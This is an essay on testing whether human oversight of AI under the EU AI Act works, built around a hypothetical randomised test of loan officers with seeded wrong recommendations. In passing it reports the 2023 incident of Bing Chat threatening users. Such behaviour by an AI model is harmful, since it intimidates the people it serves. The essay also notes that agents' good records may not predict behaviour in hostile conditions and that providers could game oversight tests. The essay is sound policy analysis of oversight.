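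For private companies, the obvious place for such evidence is the conformity assessment. The compliance tools researchers have proposed so far mostly check what arrangements a company has in place. A checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes questions on whether overseers have adequate training and a suitable interface. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes checks that a company has defined and documented its oversight mechanisms and keeps audit trails. A company could pass all of these checks even if its overseers never caught a mistake.

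The mistakes can be measured. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors that the clinicians made with AI assistance to automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises Article 14 because the Act's focus on providers neglects the role of design and working conditions in causing the bias. User testing with real staff, screens and time limits would address this weakness by capturing the effects of both. The unfinished European standard on human oversight would be a suitable place for such a test.

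Affected people also need a part in this. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from a British research programme, finds that involving users from the start makes systems more trustworthy, but that meaningful co-production "remains the exception rather than the norm". Organisations can easily invite people to a workshop and then ignore them. Affected people may be most useful in helping to decide what counts as success. Experts can't do that alone because, as *Trustworthy AI and Democracy* (2025) explains, causal evidence can inform a democratic judgement but can't determine which aims or trade-offs are legitimate.

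### A test that a regulator could demand

Suppose a financial supervisor wants to know whether loan officers can catch a scoring system's mistakes, and whether the provider's explanations, instructions and training help them. It recruits 300 officers from several banks and randomly assigns them to three groups of 100. The first group works without the system. The second sees only the system's recommendations to approve or refuse. The third also gets the provider's explanations, instructions and training. Everyone decides the same 50 old applications, from borrowers whose repayment record the supervisor knows, and has the usual four minutes for each.

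In 5 of the 50 files, the system's recommendation is wrong. These seeded errors should resemble the mistakes that the system really makes, including its mistakes about the self-employed. The supervisor has to choose them, because a provider could pick errors that anyone would spot. The results might look like this:

| Arrangement | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed | Difference | Wrong decisions out of 5,000 |
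|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | | | | 900 |
| System alone | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 500 |
| Officers with recommendations only | 95% | 85% | 10 points | 650 |
| Officers with the full package | 97% | 60% | 37 points | 435 |

The difference column measures how well officers tell good advice from bad. It is zero for an officer who follows all advice and 100 for one who follows all the good advice and none of the bad. A friendlier screen that made officers two percentage points more likely to follow both kinds wouldn't change it.

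That column concerns reliance, so the supervisor should also ask about trust. It could have officers estimate how many of every 100 recommendations are right for salaried and for self-employed applicants. If the true figures are 94 and 74, an officer who answers 90 for both is 4 points too low for salaried applicants and 16 too high for the self-employed. An officer who answers 93 and 78 is off by only 1 and 4. If nine in ten applicants are salaried, the two officers' average estimates differ by 1.5 points, so a survey of overall trust would hardly distinguish them.

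The supervisor publishes the pass mark before anyone sees a file. It might require officers with the package to make fewer wrong decisions than the system would alone, and to catch at least half of the seeded errors. In this example they make fewer wrong decisions (435 against 500) but catch only 40% of the seeded errors, so the arrangement fails. A supervisor who set the mark afterwards would be under pressure to accept 40%, especially as the package clearly helps.

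Nobody can discover the correct mark by experiment. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) describes how hard it is to set thresholds for effective oversight when there is "no ground truth" for what is safe enough. The choice depends on how much harm an error does and who suffers it, so refused applicants should have a say in it. They might insist on a separate mark for wrongful refusals, which a bank has less reason to worry about than bad loans.

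The test takes 1,000 hours of officers' time, or €40,000 in wages at an assumed €40 an hour, plus the cost of designing and running it. That is modest for a system that scores hundreds of thousands of people but a lot for a start-up. Using fewer officers would save money but make the result less precise. The package's 25-point advantage in catching errors is uncertain by roughly 6 points either way with 100 officers in each group, and by about 20 with ten.

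A failed test would be a reason to stop the provider from counting the officer as a safeguard in its risk management, but not a reason to remove him. The provider would then have to reduce the risk in some other way, such as sending all self-employed applicants to a specialist. Even after a pass, the bank should go on hiding test files among the real ones, because officers who know they are being tested probably pay more attention than usual.

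### Rights that need no experiment

The test can't settle whether the bank should tell the shopkeeper why it refused her. The argument that people have a right to know about the use of AI, whatever it does to their trust, also supports giving them reasons and a way to contest the decision. The bank owes the shopkeeper both because it has power over her. Similarly, a defendant is entitled to a lawyer whether or not studies show that lawyers raise public confidence in the courts.

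This defeats any demand that such rights first be shown to affect trust. They can still be tested, because a right can fail in practice. Courts can check whether defendants' lawyers turn up and have read the file. Regulators can check whether applicants understand the bank's reasons and whether an appeal ever changes a decision. If the reasons turn out to be useless, the bank should give better ones. But if a measure exists only to reduce risk and doesn't, abolishing it is also a sensible option, as when a second reviewer adds more errors than she catches.

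Good test results can also make an unjust use of AI look respectable. Police in Detroit wrongfully arrested a Black man after a false match by their facial recognition system. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had estimated the system's error rate at 96%. Better oversight might have prevented that arrest, but many critics of police facial recognition object to the surveillance itself, and a more accurate system would worry them more. Green accepts this point, so his procedure addresses forbidden uses before evidence about performance.

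Calls for more evidence can also delay regulation, and Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that industries have long made them for that purpose. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The existing evidence on AI is also skewed, because companies disclose selectively and some harms are hard to measure. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong after its chatbot Bing Chat threatened users in 2023.

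Casper and colleagues accept the value of evidence but want the first rules to be ones that produce it, and they set out 15 regulatory goals for doing so. This matters for the AI Act because nobody can measure whether a bank's officers catch mistakes if the bank keeps no logs. It would therefore be circular to demand proof that logs are useful before requiring them.

Requiring evidence can protect the public or expose it to risk, depending on who must provide the evidence. If lawmakers must prove that a rule works before they adopt it, the company carries on in the meantime and applicants bear the risk. Under Green's proposal, the agency must prove that its safeguard works before it uses the algorithm, so the algorithm is delayed until there is evidence. The drawback is that the agency keeps its existing human decision-makers while it waits, and they may be worse than the algorithm.

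### Trust as a dangerous target

There are easier ways to raise trust in an AI system than making it trustworthy. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, argue that people trust chatbots because they write fluently, seem human, respond quickly and consistently, and are easy to use. None of these is among the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Meeting the requirements might lower trust, because a chatbot that discloses its error rate seems less competent. Gulati and Oliver suggest thinking of chatbots as skilled salespeople working for the company that deploys them.

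Gulati and Oliver's paper is an essay that draws on earlier research, and it doesn't measure how much each feature matters. But it shows a problem with basing rules on whatever makes people trust AI. Charm can make people trust a system, so taken literally, this approach would require lawmakers to mandate charm. Gulati and Oliver therefore want two frameworks, one to explain why people trust and another to govern how companies should design their systems.

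Krüger and Wilson (2022), in *The problem with trust*, see the same temptation in policy. They read more than 100 publications on AI and society, mostly academic articles and government strategies, and found that many treat the public's trust as a resource to extract, because AI systems need data from willing users. For example, a 2017 World Economic Forum report said that whether people are comfortable with AI "may already be moot", yet called for building trust in it. Krüger and Wilson chose their sample selectively, so it can't show how common this attitude is.

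These criticisms rule out average trust as a measure of success, but they are less damaging to calibration. A provider can raise trust with a warm tone of voice, but that alone won't help officers reject the wrong recommendations and keep following the right ones. Providers could still game the test by coaching officers on the kinds of error they expect it to contain, so the supervisor would need to vary the errors each time.

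However, calibrating trust to accuracy can miss part of what matters to the person affected. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) imagine a health insurer that uses a certified system to predict illness and sets premiums accordingly. A customer may reasonably distrust the system even if it doesn't overestimate her risk, because the insurer would make more money if it did. Proof of accuracy would address only one of her worries, since she may also think that no machine should make such a decision. Paaßen and colleagues distinguish whether people will trust a compliant system from whether they should, and the supervisor can't settle the second question for her by testing the system.

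### Building distrust into institutions

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, applies an idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka to the people who oversee AI. Sztompka argues that democracies hold regular elections, divide power and let citizens go to court because nobody should simply trust officials, and that these arrangements make it safer to trust them. Overseers of AI may also lack competence or have bad incentives, so Laux argues that institutions should assume some of them will fail.

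Laux derives six principles: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limits on each institution's powers, accountability (including access to courts) and transparency. Periodic mandates, for instance, would rotate auditors so that they don't grow too close to the companies that pay them. Collective decisions work like a jury, where one corrupt member can't decide the case alone. He thinks the Act's two-person check for biometric matches should have a third member if its aim is better judgement, because two people are too few to benefit from pooling their views.

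Laux's argument counts against campaigns to make the public trust AI, but it supports testing. A supervisor who plants wrong recommendations in an officer's files is practising institutionalised distrust. Laux sees much merit in Green's demand for evidence, though he thought that finding a duty to test oversight in the Commission's draft would be reading too much into it. His reservation about testing is that a precise score for fairness can create an illusion of certainty, because people disagree about what counts as a fair decision, whereas most agree that fewer deaths are better.

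His principles need testing as much as the Act's requirements do. He admits that rotating auditors may leave them with less experience, and only evidence can show whether the gain in independence outweighs that loss. He also notes that a jury of reviewers can amplify its members' mistakes if they talk each other into the same error.

### Results that do not travel

The results of a test in one bank may not hold in another. Green cites research showing that staff respond to algorithms differently depending on local arrangements, and that judges' use of risk scores changed over time. Experiments with laypeople can give a misleading picture of how professionals behave, although he considers them a useful start.

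Countries differ in how much people trust AI and in what a test should look for. Casper and colleagues note that Western research on fairness concentrates on race and gender, whereas caste, religion and language matter more in India, which has 22 official languages. If an Indian regulator copied a European test and planted only errors that disadvantage women, a system that marked down lower-caste applicants could pass.

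New generations of AI models create a further problem, because overseers can get worse at catching errors as a model makes fewer of them. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated luggage scans for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If an update cut the scoring system's errors from 10% to 1%, the officers who passed the first test might catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. There would still be fewer errors overall, but the old test result would overstate how well the officers catch them.

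These objections are a good argument against writing one laboratory's findings into a law for 27 countries. But the less results carry over between settings, the more regulators need to test whether a requirement works in each new one. The law could specify the testing method and let results expire after, say, two years or whenever the provider substantially modifies the system. General-purpose models are harder to deal with, because companies use them for purposes that nobody tested. RAi UK describes trust as domain-specific, so a pass for credit scoring shouldn't count as a pass for financial advice, even if the same model does both.

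### The wrong word, or more than a word

Some critics think tests of trust in AI are confused from the start. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, argue that words such as "trust", "memory" and "values" carry assumptions from the study of people. When Bing Chat misbehaved, Microsoft said that long conversations could confuse the model, and limited their length. Lasser-Chere and colleagues think this wording drew attention to remedies suited to a confused person and away from technical ones, such as software that detects unusual output. They concede they can't show that different wording would have changed what Microsoft did.

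Lasser-Chere and colleagues' more useful point is that an AI agent's consistent behaviour doesn't predict what it will do in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. If an employee has been honest for ten years, people infer something about her character and expect her to be honest in a new job. An AI agent's good record shows only how it behaved under the conditions it met. Their conclusion may go too far, since engineers do learn something from past performance, but it is a good reason to include unfamiliar cases in any test.

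The supervisor's experiment does not depend on the word "trust". It records which recommendations officers follow and how accurate they expect them to be, and the same method would work equally well for a thermometer. *Trust or Check?* also avoids the dispute, by treating trust as reduced monitoring, which a researcher can measure by counting how often people check.

Other critics think that such measurements leave out what trust is. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, describe it as a moral relationship that involves honesty, respect and care over time. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. On this view, no audit or certificate can produce trust, and a community that has suffered discrimination may be right to withhold it from a system that meets every standard. Amugongo and his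 colleagues want developers to work with communities throughout a system's life and to document whom they consulted and how those people's values shaped the design.

They are right that compliance can't create a relationship. If the shopkeeper's bank has ignored her neighbourhood for decades, a well-designed test with 300 loan officers won't make her feel that the bank respects her. Regulators could at least require some of the conditions for a relationship, such as regular meetings at which the bank answers questions and reports what it changed as a result.

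But Amugongo and colleagues illustrate their approach with cases from healthcare and education and don't test whether it leads to better systems or better-placed trust. A long relationship can also create unwarranted trust. A bank could send a friendly manager to neighbourhood meetings for ten years while its system rejected good self-employed applicants, and the neighbours would need to see the error rates to find out.
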